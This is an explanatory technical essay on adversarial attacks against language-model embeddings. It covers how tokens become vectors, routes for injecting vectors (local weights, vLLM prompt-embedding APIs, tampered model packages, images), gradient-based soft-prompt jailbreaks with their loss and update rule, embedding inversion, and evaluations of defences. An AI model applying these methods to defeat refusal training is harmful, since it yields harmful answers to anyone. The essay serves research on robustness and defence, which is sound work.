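# Adversarial attacks on the text embeddings of language models, and why defences at the embedding level differ from defences on the input

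## How a language model turns text into vectors

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. It computes only with numbers, so it first replaces each piece of the text with a vector, an ordered list of numbers that often has several thousand entries. Researchers call these vectors embeddings. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for an input that makes a model go wrong. In the familiar attacks on chatbots, somebody words a typed request so that the chatbot answers a question it would otherwise decline. Somebody who runs the model on their own computer can also leave the text alone and alter the vectors. Defenders can likewise inspect or change the text, or work on the vectors, but a defence that works on one does not automatically work on the other because of how text becomes vectors.

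### From characters to probabilities

The prompt "Thanks for all the", an example from the textbook chapter *Transformers*, starts as a string of eighteen characters. A tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each word makes one token, but rarer words are split into several. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) show "Data visualization empowers" turning into "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers", with the spaces inside the tokens. English tends to need fewer tokens per word than other languages. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

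The model stores an embedding matrix $E$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each token's number is its row number. In the chapter's illustration, the four tokens of the prompt have the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224, so the model copies those four rows. Each copied row is a token embedding. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the matrix has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, as Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows.

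The lookup can also be described as a matrix multiplication. If token 5 is written as a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in the fifth place and 0 everywhere else, multiplying that vector by $E$ gives row 5. The two descriptions are interchangeable in ordinary use, but the second is more useful for understanding attacks because the multiplication also works for vectors that aren't one-hot. For example, a vector with 0.9 in one place and 0.1 in another gives a blend of two rows that doesn't belong to any token.

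A row of $E$ is the same wherever its token appears in the sentence, so the model also needs information about order. Some models add a second vector for each position, and others build position into the later layers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers called transformer blocks. A small model may have 12 blocks, the largest version of GPT-3 has 96, and some later models have more. For each position, a block takes in one vector and outputs another of the same length, called a hidden state.

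Inside a block, only attention combines information from different positions. For each position, it computes a weighted sum over the vectors at that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the first block, the hidden state at "the" already depends on "Thanks", so a change to one token embedding can change the hidden states at every later position. According to *Transformers*, the hidden states in the lower blocks mostly represent the current token, and those in the top blocks mostly represent the token that should come next.

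To predict the next token, the model takes the final hidden state $h$ at the last position and multiplies it by an output matrix $W$, which again has one row per token. (In many models $W$ is simply $E$, used a second time.) The product $z = Wh$ holds one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compress output matrices. It also matters for attacks, because an attacker who wants a certain next word needs only to raise its logit relative to the other logits.

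A good model should give "fish" a high probability after "Thanks for all the". Jurafsky and Martin give an illustrative distribution for a similar prompt, "So long and thanks for", with .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". These four probabilities already add up to 1, whereas a real softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text, looks up its row in $E$ and runs the computation again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

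Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, have a compact notation for all this. They write $E(x_i)$ for the embedding of token $x_i$ and $f$ for everything after the lookup, so that the logits for a prompt of $n$ tokens are

$$f\big(E(x_1), \ldots, E(x_n)\big).$$

The function $f$ accepts any sequence of vectors of the right length, without checking that they came from $E$. A text attack changes characters, words or tokens, so $f$ still receives rows of the embedding matrix. An embedding attack exploits the missing check by changing the vectors directly, to values that need not match any token.

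### One vector for a whole text

Search engines and classifiers often need a single vector for a whole sentence or document. This is a sentence embedding, and it comes from the other end of the network. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2025), in *EmbeddingGemma*, describe a typical case, Google's small open model for the purpose. It is an encoder, a transformer in which attention runs in both directions, so that each position also draws on later ones. Its 24 layers produce one hidden state of 768 numbers per token. The model averages them,

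$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i,$$

and passes the average through two learned linear maps, the first of which stretches it to 3,072 numbers and the second of which brings it back to 768.

The averaging step is called mean pooling. Sentence-BERT and E5, two widely used families of encoders, also use it, while the original BERT takes the hidden state of a special marker at the start of the text, as *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) explains. Other systems take the last token's hidden state, the largest value in each dimension (max pooling), or a weighted average with learned weights. In tests by Schechter Vera and colleagues, the simple methods tended to do better than learned weights.

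Two systems then compare texts by the angle between their sentence embeddings, usually through the cosine similarity

$$\operatorname{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which ignores the length of the vectors and keeps only their direction. An attack on such a system therefore has to turn a vector, and lengthening it achieves nothing.

Pooling affects how much a change in one hidden state changes the text's vector. Under mean pooling, if one of twenty hidden states moves by some distance, the average moves by a twentieth of that distance. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes this dilution for signals that are active in only a few tokens, and adds that max pooling preserves such signals but is more sensitive to outliers. The dilution is not reliable protection against an attacker, because changing one word changes one token embedding, and attention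 can carry the effect into all twenty hidden states before they are averaged.

### Counting the prompts

An attacker who can set the vectors has more choices than one who can only write the prompt. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) gives a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and a vector length of 4,096 for a model like LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta. Twenty positions then allow $32{,}000^{20}$ prompts, or about $10^{90}$, though the true number is somewhat lower because a tokenizer never outputs certain sequences. The vectors for twenty positions contain $20 \times 4{,}096 = 81{,}920$ numbers, so each prompt is one point in a space of 81,920 dimensions, and an attacker who sets the vectors can also choose points that match no prompt.

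Newer models have much larger vocabularies. The table shows the same calculation for the sizes that Kadav and colleagues collected from official configurations, except that the vector length in the first row comes from Press.

| Model | Vocabulary | Numbers per token | Prompts of 20 tokens | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | about $10^{90}$ | 81,920 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 202,048 | 5,120 | about $10^{106}$ | 102,400 |
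| Qwen3.5 4B | 248,320 | 2,560 | about $10^{108}$ | 51,200 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 2,560 | about $10^{108}$ | 51,200 |

Almost no points in this space correspond to prompts, even though there are $10^{90}$ prompts. If we divide the space of the first row as coarsely as possible, by recording only whether each of the 81,920 numbers is positive or negative, we get $2^{81{,}920}$ regions, or about $10^{24{,}660}$. Even if every prompt had a region to itself, only one region in $10^{24{,}570}$ would contain a prompt. A modern vocabulary adds eighteen orders of magnitude to the number of prompts, but the fraction of regions containing one is still negligible.

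The count shows that most points an embedding attack can reach do not match any token, but showing that these points are dangerous takes further evidence. Ordinary training evaluates $f$ only at rows of the embedding matrix, so nobody chose its behaviour elsewhere, though a function can still behave well between its training points. The distance between the rows also matters, and the count does not measure it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, report that their attacks end at embeddings that "do not correspond to words". Getting back to text requires a projection, which replaces each altered vector with a token from the vocabulary, usually the nearest, and so produces a different input from the one the attacker found.

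### What counts as an attack, and as a success

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has computed in order to cause a neural network to make an error. Schwinn and colleagues trace the idea to 2014 work by Szegedy and others, who found that imperceptible changes to an input could lead a network to a wrong prediction. In an image, such a change might make a pixel one per cent brighter. A similarly small change can be made to a word's embedding, though not to the word itself.

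For a chatbot, the error is usually a harmful answer. After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it refusal training, which raises the probability that it will refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a harmful answer despite this training. When a model refuses, it starts by giving a high probability to tokens such as "Sorry", and Hase and colleagues observe that the rest of an answer is usually consistent with its first words. Whether a jailbreak succeeds therefore depends largely on the first few tokens of the answer.

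Attackers use the gradient to shift those probabilities efficiently. They first choose a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the wanted output a high probability. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each input number changes. For twenty tokens in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, it contains 81,920 rates of change, and a single backward pass computes them all. The attacker moves the input numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process. A text attacker can compute the same gradient but cannot simply follow it, because a small step from a token's row leads to a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

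A norm measures the size of a step or of a whole change. The Euclidean norm of a vector $v$ is its ordinary length, $\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$, and the maximum norm $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among its entries. A change of 0.01 in each of 4,096 numbers has a maximum norm of 0.01 but a Euclidean norm of 0.64. Many studies set a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, the largest distance by which the attack may move a vector, and a value of $\varepsilon$ means little unless the norm is also given. In image research, the radius is meant to keep changes too small for a human viewer to notice. That reason doesn't apply to token embeddings, because nobody looks at them, and Schwinn and colleagues run their attack without a radius.

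Attacks also differ in what they require. The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by their knowledge and capabilities, among other things. According to CADE's summary, *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, white-box attackers have full knowledge of the system and black-box attackers have only limited access. For a language model, white-box access normally means having the weights, the numbers set by training, and so being able to compute the gradient. Black-box access may mean only sending text and reading the reply. An embedding attack needs white-box knowledge and a way to insert vectors, and most users of a commercial chatbot have no way to insert them.

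The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack produces the intended behaviour. This rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Hase and colleagues count the attack prompts that lead to a jailbreak, with another language model, Llama-3-70B, as the judge. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), the attack aims to keep a model from finishing its answer, and an attempt succeeds when the output reaches a limit of 4,000 tokens. Even without an attack, 2 per cent of the model's outputs reached that limit. Percentages from the two works measure different failures, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

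### Where a defence can stand

An input-level defence checks or changes the text or tokens before the model looks up their embeddings. For example, a perplexity filter measures how improbable a prompt's text is and rejects gibberish, which many automated text attacks produce. SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of the prompt and returns an answer that agrees with the majority of the model's responses.

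Embedding-level defences act at or after the lookup, and there are two kinds. The first changes the vectors while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. For example, the defence of Hase and colleagues adds random noise to the token embeddings in several copies of the user's text, then chooses each of the first tokens of the answer by a vote across the copies. The second kind changes the weights by training the model on altered vectors, so that it learns to behave well despite the alterations. This is called continuous adversarial training when developers perturb the token embeddings, and latent adversarial training when they perturb the hidden states. Someone who downloads a model can delete a noise-adding step from the surrounding code, but the effects of training come with the weights and take more work to remove. The best test of either kind, and of text filters too, is an attack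 designed with knowledge of the defence, known as an adaptive attack.

In theory, protecting a model at the vector level also seems to protect it at the text level, but not the reverse. Every text becomes a sequence of vectors, so a model that behaved well on all vectors would behave well on all texts. A text filter, however, does nothing against an attacker whose input bypasses it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training: defences that rely on assumptions about a trigger's form and position may fail when the trigger is a vector.

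The reassuring part of that argument holds only if the model behaves well on all vectors. Training that protects a model only within a radius $\varepsilon$ of ordinary prompts gives a much weaker guarantee. Swapping one word for another moves a token embedding by the full distance between two rows of $E$, which may be far more than $\varepsilon$, and a text attack may swap twenty words at once. Researchers have to test each defence experimentally to find out whether robustness to small movements in every direction helps against large jumps between a few permitted points.

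## Who can change the vectors directly

Most users of a language model type into a web page or send text through an API (an interface for other programs). The provider's computers look up the vectors for that text, so these users can't set them directly. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues wrote that researchers had mostly ignored embedding attacks because they wanted attacks that would also work on commercial models, which usually accept only natural language.

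An attacker can still bypass the embedding lookup by running the model on their own hardware, sending vectors to a server that accepts them, tampering with a copy that other people will run, or uploading an image to a model that accepts images.

### Running a downloaded model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read and overwrite every vector, compute exact gradients and retry as often as they like, with no provider to filter or log the attempts. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, argue that this access is enough for a good deal of misuse, such as producing propaganda in bulk. They also describe a use unrelated to refusals. An embedding attack can reveal whether a model still contains information that developers trained it to forget, a process known as unlearning.

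The main limit is that the attack affects only the attacker's own copy of the model. Nobody can paste the altered vectors into a commercial chatbot, and a different model has a different embedding matrix, often with vectors of another length. The attacker is also limited to the capabilities of open models, although that restriction has weakened. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) puts open models only several months behind the best closed ones.

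### Sending vectors to a server

Some server software accepts vectors over the network, including vLLM, an open-source program for running language models as a service. According to its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a client may send a table of numbers in place of text, with one row per token position, and the rows need not come from the model's vocabulary. The feature has ordinary uses. The chip maker NVIDIA, whose own server software also offers it, mentions storing the vectors of frequently used prompts to save time. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* gives the example of a retrieval system whose output goes straight into the model.

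According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, anyone sending vectors needs the model's embedding layer or a compatible one. If the server runs a public model, an attacker could download it to get the embedding layer and compute gradients, then work out the vectors on their own machine and send them to the server. With a private model, they would have to search by trial and error, because the server returns answers but not gradients.

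How much of the prompt the sender controls depends on the interface. In vLLM's Completions API, vectors can represent the entire prompt, including the operator's standing instructions and the markers that separate speakers. The Chat Completions API adds those markers itself but accepts vectors in any message, mixed with text. An older version of vLLM's documentation mentions only the Completions API, so support for vectors has since expanded. A text filter cannot inspect the parts of a request supplied as vectors. Size limits also leave room for long inputs. Dynamo, a server from NVIDIA, accepts up to 10 MB of vectors, enough for more than 1,200 positions at 4,096 numbers each and two bytes per number.

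Operators have to switch the feature on, which limits the attacker. The vLLM documentation warns them to do so only "for trusted users", because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. An attacker therefore needs an operator who has enabled the feature and given access to somebody untrustworthy.

That warning about crashes proved justified in November 2025, when a serious flaw in the feature became public as CVE-2025-62164. A client can send its numbers as a sparse tensor, which lists only the nonzero entries and their positions in the table. vLLM loaded these lists without checking that the positions lay inside the table, and PyTorch, the underlying library, leaves that check off by default. When vLLM expanded the list into a full table, an invalid position could make it write to memory outside the table. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's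 vulnerability database, this could crash the server and potentially let the sender run code on it. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.2 until the patch in 0.11.1. The official record, MITRE's *VLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025), rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10 and includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 24 November 2025, that lists no exploitation.

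The patch was incomplete. According to OSV's January advisory, *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), it only switched prompt embeddings off by default, so an operator who switched them back on still had the flaw. The vLLM developer DarkLight1337 (2025) had proposed the same default in May 2025 to bring start-up times back to normal. Version 0.13.0 added the missing check. In June 2026, NVD published a separate record for the remaining flaw, again listing memory corruption as a possible consequence. A different crash followed in July. In versions from 0.12.0 until the fix in 0.24.0, a request containing only prompt embeddings shut down the whole server if the model used M-RoPE, a method of encoding positions. OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) adds that any remote user allowed to send a completion request could cause this.

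All of these were memory-safety and crash flaws. They were triggered by false positions in a list or by a kind of request the software couldn't handle, regardless of what the vectors meant to the language model. The records show that the interface exists, but not that any operator has opened it to untrusted people or that anyone has sent adversarial embeddings through it.

### Tampering with a model that other people will run

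Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams consider an attacker who publishes a doctored copy of an open model on a platform such as Hugging Face. The copy keeps the genuine weights but adds code that alters the embedding layer's output while the model runs. Because the weights and the user's text are unchanged, scanning them does not detect the attack. The attacker prepares the alterations in advance and depends on other people to download the package.

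Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, first compared 50 words that made Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse a request with 50 words that did not. The embeddings of the two groups fell into largely separate clusters, and a flat boundary in 50 dimensions classified them with 97.5 per cent accuracy. That accuracy would be weak evidence if it was measured on the words used to fit the boundary, because a flat boundary in 50 dimensions can perfectly separate 100 points, split into two groups at random, more than half the time. The clusters are better evidence because they appeared in only three dimensions and without labels.

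The attack weakens the component of a word's vector that marks it as harmful and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. On 520 harmful requests, it succeeded 88.61 per cent of the time on average across five models. If it weakened the component too much, the model lost the meaning of the word and, in one case, answered a request about a bomb with a cocktail recipe that used Bombay Sapphire gin.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, found a similar progression with a simpler change to the vectors of the most dangerous words. After a small shift the model still refused, and after a large one it wandered off the subject, but in between there was a range in which it understood the request and complied. Their attack reached an average success rate of 96.43 per cent on six models and 150 requests. Both teams also tested defences:

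| Defence | Zhang and colleagues: success (%) | Yuan and colleagues: success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.61 | 96.43 |
| Protective text placed before the prompt | 49.08 | not tested |
| SmoothLLM (random character changes) | 60.15 | 97.33 |
| Fine-tuning with 300 extra safety examples | 77.39 | 77.22 |

The SmoothLLM results look contradictory. Yuan and colleagues explain theirs partly by saying that random character changes seldom hit the dangerous word, whose vectors the attack alters after the lookup anyway. But Zhang and colleagues found that both SmoothLLM and the protective text helped considerably. A defence on the text can't undo a change to the vectors, but the text it adds or alters still reaches the model and can influence the answer. The average for fine-tuning also combines very different results. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the attack's success rate fell to 45 per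 cent on Llama 3.1 but stayed near 99 per cent on Mistral.

The reported success rates are probably somewhat too high. In both papers, the attack tries alterations until a classifier labels the answer harmful, and the same classifier (or, for Zhang and colleagues, the same underlying model, GPT-4o) then determines whether the attack succeeded. Each further try is therefore another chance for a harmless answer to be counted as a success. Yuan and colleagues' attack needed about 42 queries per request on average when the model chose tokens with some randomness. When the model always chose the most probable token, average success fell to 77.72 per cent.

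A doctored model may also be detectable because it performs worse. Zhang and colleagues measured average losses of 5.63 percentage points on a test of truthfulness and 7.77 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which Gemma 2 fell from 72 to 57 per cent. They acknowledge that a filter on the model's output could still catch harmful answers. Both teams recommend comparing files with their published hashes (short fingerprints that change when a file changes), which would expose the added code.

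The attacker's gain is less clear. The harmful answers go to whoever asks for them, so the plausible victim is a company that believes it is offering its customers a safe model. But an attacker who can run code on that company's computers has more profitable options than altering embeddings. The experiments are good evidence that refusals depend on fragile features of the vectors, but much weaker evidence that criminals would choose this method.

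### Uploading images and sound

If a model accepts images or sound, an attacker can also change the vectors through those inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a separate encoder turns each image or recording into vectors and the model combines them with the vectors for the text. An image encoder's output is not restricted to a fixed vocabulary. Somebody who uploads a picture can therefore change the vectors by changing the pixels, without special access to the server. Many commercial chatbots allow uploads.

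This control is indirect, however, because the attacker can reach only the vectors that the encoder produces for some picture. If a person is going to look at the picture, the changes to the pixels also have to stay small. Computing the gradient requires the encoder's weights, and usually the language model's too. Without them, an attacker can query the system repeatedly, or develop the image on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Of 65 works whose experiments Jain and colleagues compare, 36 assume black-box access, without the weights, and 16 assume white-box access, with them. Some of these attacks do not depend on finely tuned vectors, because writing an instruction into the picture can be enough.

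Some servers also accept image embeddings computed by the client, so an attacker can submit the desired vectors directly instead of finding an image that produces them. According to NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal*, Dynamo rejects images, audio and precomputed embeddings unless the operator enables them, as a precaution against untrusted sources. vLLM has a similar setting for precomputed embeddings.

### Why not just fine-tune the model?

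One objection to worrying about embedding attacks on downloaded models is that anyone who holds the weights can change them. A little fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, would remove the refusals for good, so an attacker may have no reason to search for strange vectors.

Fine-tuning a model this way now takes very little data. *Fool's Gold* (2026) lists attacks that need only a handful of examples, and one that needs a single unlabelled prompt. Another technique, directional ablation, finds and removes a direction in the hidden states that causes the model to refuse, with no training on harmful answers.

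The newest broad comparison also supports the objection. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and searched for the best settings for each pairing of model and method. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests, and considered only settings that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by at most a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. The strongest kind of fine-tuning averaged 0.84 and ordinary full fine-tuning 0.82, while the embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

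Schwinn and colleagues reply that embedding attacks take less computing than fine-tuning and succeed at least as often, a comparison that the next section examines. Even if they are right, the difference can hardly matter much to someone who wants to keep an unrestricted model, because they would need to fine-tune it only once but would have to supply the altered vectors with every request.

Embedding attacks are useful for testing even models that will only ever receive text. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this kind of testing to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. Testers can't try every prompt, so the worst answer they find shows only that the model is at least that bad. An embedding attack isn't limited to vectors that text can produce, so it might reveal weaknesses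 that nobody has yet found a prompt for.

Che and colleagues assembled 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained to forget hazardous biology, and tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six kinds of tampering. Versions that were more vulnerable to attacks on embeddings or hidden states also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. The team then used the results of four attacks to predict each version's worst result under text attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included some tampering attacks.

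Fine-tuning did give a cautious estimate of the worst case, though. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The team then used a text attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of them had not seen, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60. The correlations were weaker with this attack, and only those for pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and for fine-tuning on harmless text clearly held. In a smaller experiment with nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering and text attacks. All the models in both experiments derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so other families may behave differently.

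An embedding attack is a worthwhile extra test, but a developer who wants a safety margin should also try fine-tuning. Embedding attacks are the greatest practical threat where the attacker can't change the weights, most clearly on a server that accepts vectors. They also have an advantage over fine-tuning in tests of unlearning, because fine-tuning on the forgotten subject might teach it to the model again, while an embedding attack doesn't change the weights.

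### Reading vectors

Some attackers only want to read vectors. Many companies store sentence embeddings of their documents in databases for search, sometimes assuming that nobody can turn the embeddings back into text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested that assumption on two commercial embedding models and an older open one. Their attacker has obtained some stored vectors and can send their own texts to the embedding model, but cannot see inside it and changes nothing.

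The attack used one trained model to guess the text behind a stolen vector and a second to correct the guess. After each correction, it embedded the new guess and compared the result with the stolen vector, for up to five rounds. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related prompts and 24.5 per cent of general instructions word for word, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long and many of the health prompts may have followed stock phrasing, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on long documents or clinical notes.

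Training a model to resist altered vectors does nothing against an attacker who only reads the database, because that attacker never gives the model an altered vector. The remedy is to control who can read the database. Restricting access doesn't stop somebody from writing a text whose sentence embedding lands where they want it, a separate attack covered in its own section below.

Prompt embeddings sent to a server can also reveal the prompt. NVIDIA lists privacy among the reasons for sending vectors instead of text, but they give almost no privacy if the model is public and the client sends its token embeddings unaltered. Each vector is then a row of $E$, and anyone with a copy of the matrix can look up its token.

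## How an attack on token embeddings is computed and what it achieves

An attacker who can set the embedding vectors still has to find values that make the model comply. Most embedding attacks do this using the gradient, much as in ordinary training, except that the attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the vectors until the model gives the desired output.

### Choosing a reply and making it likely

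The attacker first writes the opening of a reply, usually a sentence that agrees to the request and repeats its subject. Schwinn and colleagues leave the harmful details out of this opening and rely on the model to generate them once it has produced the opening.

Let $e$ be the vectors that the model receives and $r_1, \ldots, r_m$ the tokens of the chosen opening. The loss is

$$L(e) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(r_j \mid e, r_1, \ldots, r_{j-1}).$$

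Suppose the opening has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. The model would then write both tokens with probability 0.05, and the loss would be about 3.0. If both probabilities rose to 0.99, the loss would fall to 0.02.

The attacker places the opening after the prompt and gets all these probabilities from a single run of the model. During the search, the model predicts each word of the opening from the correct earlier words, but in the finished attack it has to write them all itself. The average loss can therefore be low even if the model is still unlikely to choose the correct first word.

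The attacker then repeats one small change to the vectors:

$$e^{(t+1)} = e^{(t)} - \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(e^{(t)})\big).$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0, if the entry is exactly 0), so nearly every number moves by the step size $\alpha$, however steep the loss is. Schwinn and colleagues' 2023 attack needed about ten times as many steps without the sign. (The formula in that paper has a plus where the later one has a minus. The plus is evidently a mistake, because it would make the opening less likely.) In their 2024 work, they also tried ordinary gradient descent, a rescaled version and one with momentum, and found the signed steps the most stable.

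The attacker can also choose an output other than a harmful answer. For example, the attack mentioned earlier optimises an embedding to keep a reasoning model from finishing.

### A toy model with two numbers per token

Suppose each token embedding had only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the model refused whenever the refusal score $s(e) = 2x - y$ was above 0. Token A has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and scores 1.8, so the model refuses. The score takes the place of the loss, and the attacker wants to lower it. Its gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so a signed step of 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from $x$ and adds 0.5 to $y$.

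| | Vector | Score | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.8 | refuses |
| After one step | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.3 | refuses |
| After two steps | (0.0, 1.2) | −1.2 | answers |

A perturbation radius could have prevented this. If neither number may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can lower the score by at most $3\varepsilon$, so they need a radius above 0.6. With a radius of 0.5, they could lower the score only to 0.3, and the model would still refuse.

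If a score is a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, with weights $w_i$, changing each number by $\varepsilon$ can change the score by up to $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Long vectors help the attacker because many tiny changes add up. If a vector had 4,096 numbers and every weight had size 1, changing each number by 0.001 could shift the score by about 4. Unlike a weighted sum, a real model's loss has a gradient that changes as the vector changes, so the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step.

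### Why the gradient is less useful for tokens

A text attack can't take small steps like those in the toy model. It has to jump from one token's vector to another's, and the gradient only estimates what a jump from $e$ to $e'$ will do:

$$L(e') \approx L(e) + \nabla L(e) \cdot (e' - e).$$

In the toy model the estimate is exact because the score is a weighted sum. In a real model it gets less reliable as the distance between embeddings grows, and distinct tokens can be far apart. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known text attack that uses gradients, therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on them to check which actually lower the loss.

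Schwinn and colleagues report that, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, their attack takes 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, while GCG takes more than 1,300 seconds. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) compares two attacks that follow the gradient of the embeddings. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the attack that could use any vectors succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time. The other had to return to real tokens before each run of the model and succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time, even though it had 60 tokens to work with and more than one try per request.

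### Reusable vectors, new positions and limits

In an individual attack, the attacker computes new vectors for every request. In a universal attack, they look for one set of vectors $u$ that works for many requests, by minimising the average loss:

$$\min_u \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(e_i \,\|\, u),$$

where $e_i$ holds the vectors of request $i$, $L_i$ is the loss for the reply chosen for it, and $\|$ means that $u$ follows $e_i$. The attacker can then add $u$ to requests that played no part in the search.

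A universal attack on one model is still unlikely to work on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested this by optimising 80 vectors on one model and giving them to others whose embeddings had the same length, so that they could accept the vectors. It concludes that such attacks fail to transfer.

The attacker also decides which positions to alter. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues changed either a block of tokens after the request or the whole prompt. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues appended 1, 5 or 20 new vectors, often called a soft prompt, to the unchanged request because they feared that altering the request's own vectors would reduce the quality of the answer.

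Neither version had a perturbation radius, but 200 steps of 0.001 can move each number in an embedding by at most 0.2 from its starting value.

Easley and Farquhar limited the attacker differently, by varying the share of each embedding that the attack could change. When the attack could change the whole embedding, it succeeded 49.2 per cent of the time against a model they had trained to resist it. It succeeded more often than that against the ordinary Gemma model, even when it could change only one number in 32.

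### What appended vectors did to Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral

*Soft Prompt Threats*, the 2024 study by Schwinn and colleagues, established embedding attacks as a threat to open-weight chatbots. Its two versions report different tests. In the first, they used 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, ran the attack for 200 steps on each, and checked the model's output after every tenth step. They counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. The table shows how much this criterion affected the results on Llama 2.

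| Appended vectors | First output that began as intended (%) | Any of 20 outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8 | 89.4 |
| 5 | 58.8 | 96.7 |
| 20 | 68.5 | 100 |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 20 outputs is scored as harmful is a reasonable measure of what a patient attacker could obtain, but it has the same weakness as the repeated tries in the experiments with doctored models. If each output had a 5 per cent chance of being harmless but scored as harmful, and these errors were independent, a set of 20 outputs would contain at least one such error 64 per cent of the time.

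Phrase matching can also make an attack look weaker than it was. On Mistral, the universal attack was scored as succeeding on 508 of the 520 requests, or 97.7 per cent. The appendix lists 12 requests that almost always failed, and 11 of them contain the word "illegal". Lists of refusal phrases can include that word, so the scorer may have marked some answers as refusals just because they repeated the request.

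For the final version, Schwinn and colleagues switched to HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and used a judge model to assess the answers. They still counted an attack as successful if any of 20 outputs succeeded. The success rate was 100 per cent on Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 3 70B and two models with a defence called circuit breaking, which a later section covers.

The results for Mistral and Vicuna provide little evidence of how well the attack works, because these models have weak refusals to begin with. When other researchers later tested a Mistral chatbot, it gave harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests without any attack. In the study by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack did not significantly change how toxic Vicuna's answers were. Llama 2 is a much better test, and the attack made its answers significantly more toxic.

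Even the results for Llama 2 may be inflated. According to the appendix, the model generated 100 tokens after the request, the altered vectors and the chosen opening, which seems to mean that the researchers supplied the opening instead of waiting for the model to write it. If so, part of the success is due to the opening. In their 2023 experiment, Schwinn and colleagues did check whether Llama 2 gave the opening, and it did so for every request after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes, but they didn't measure what the model wrote next.

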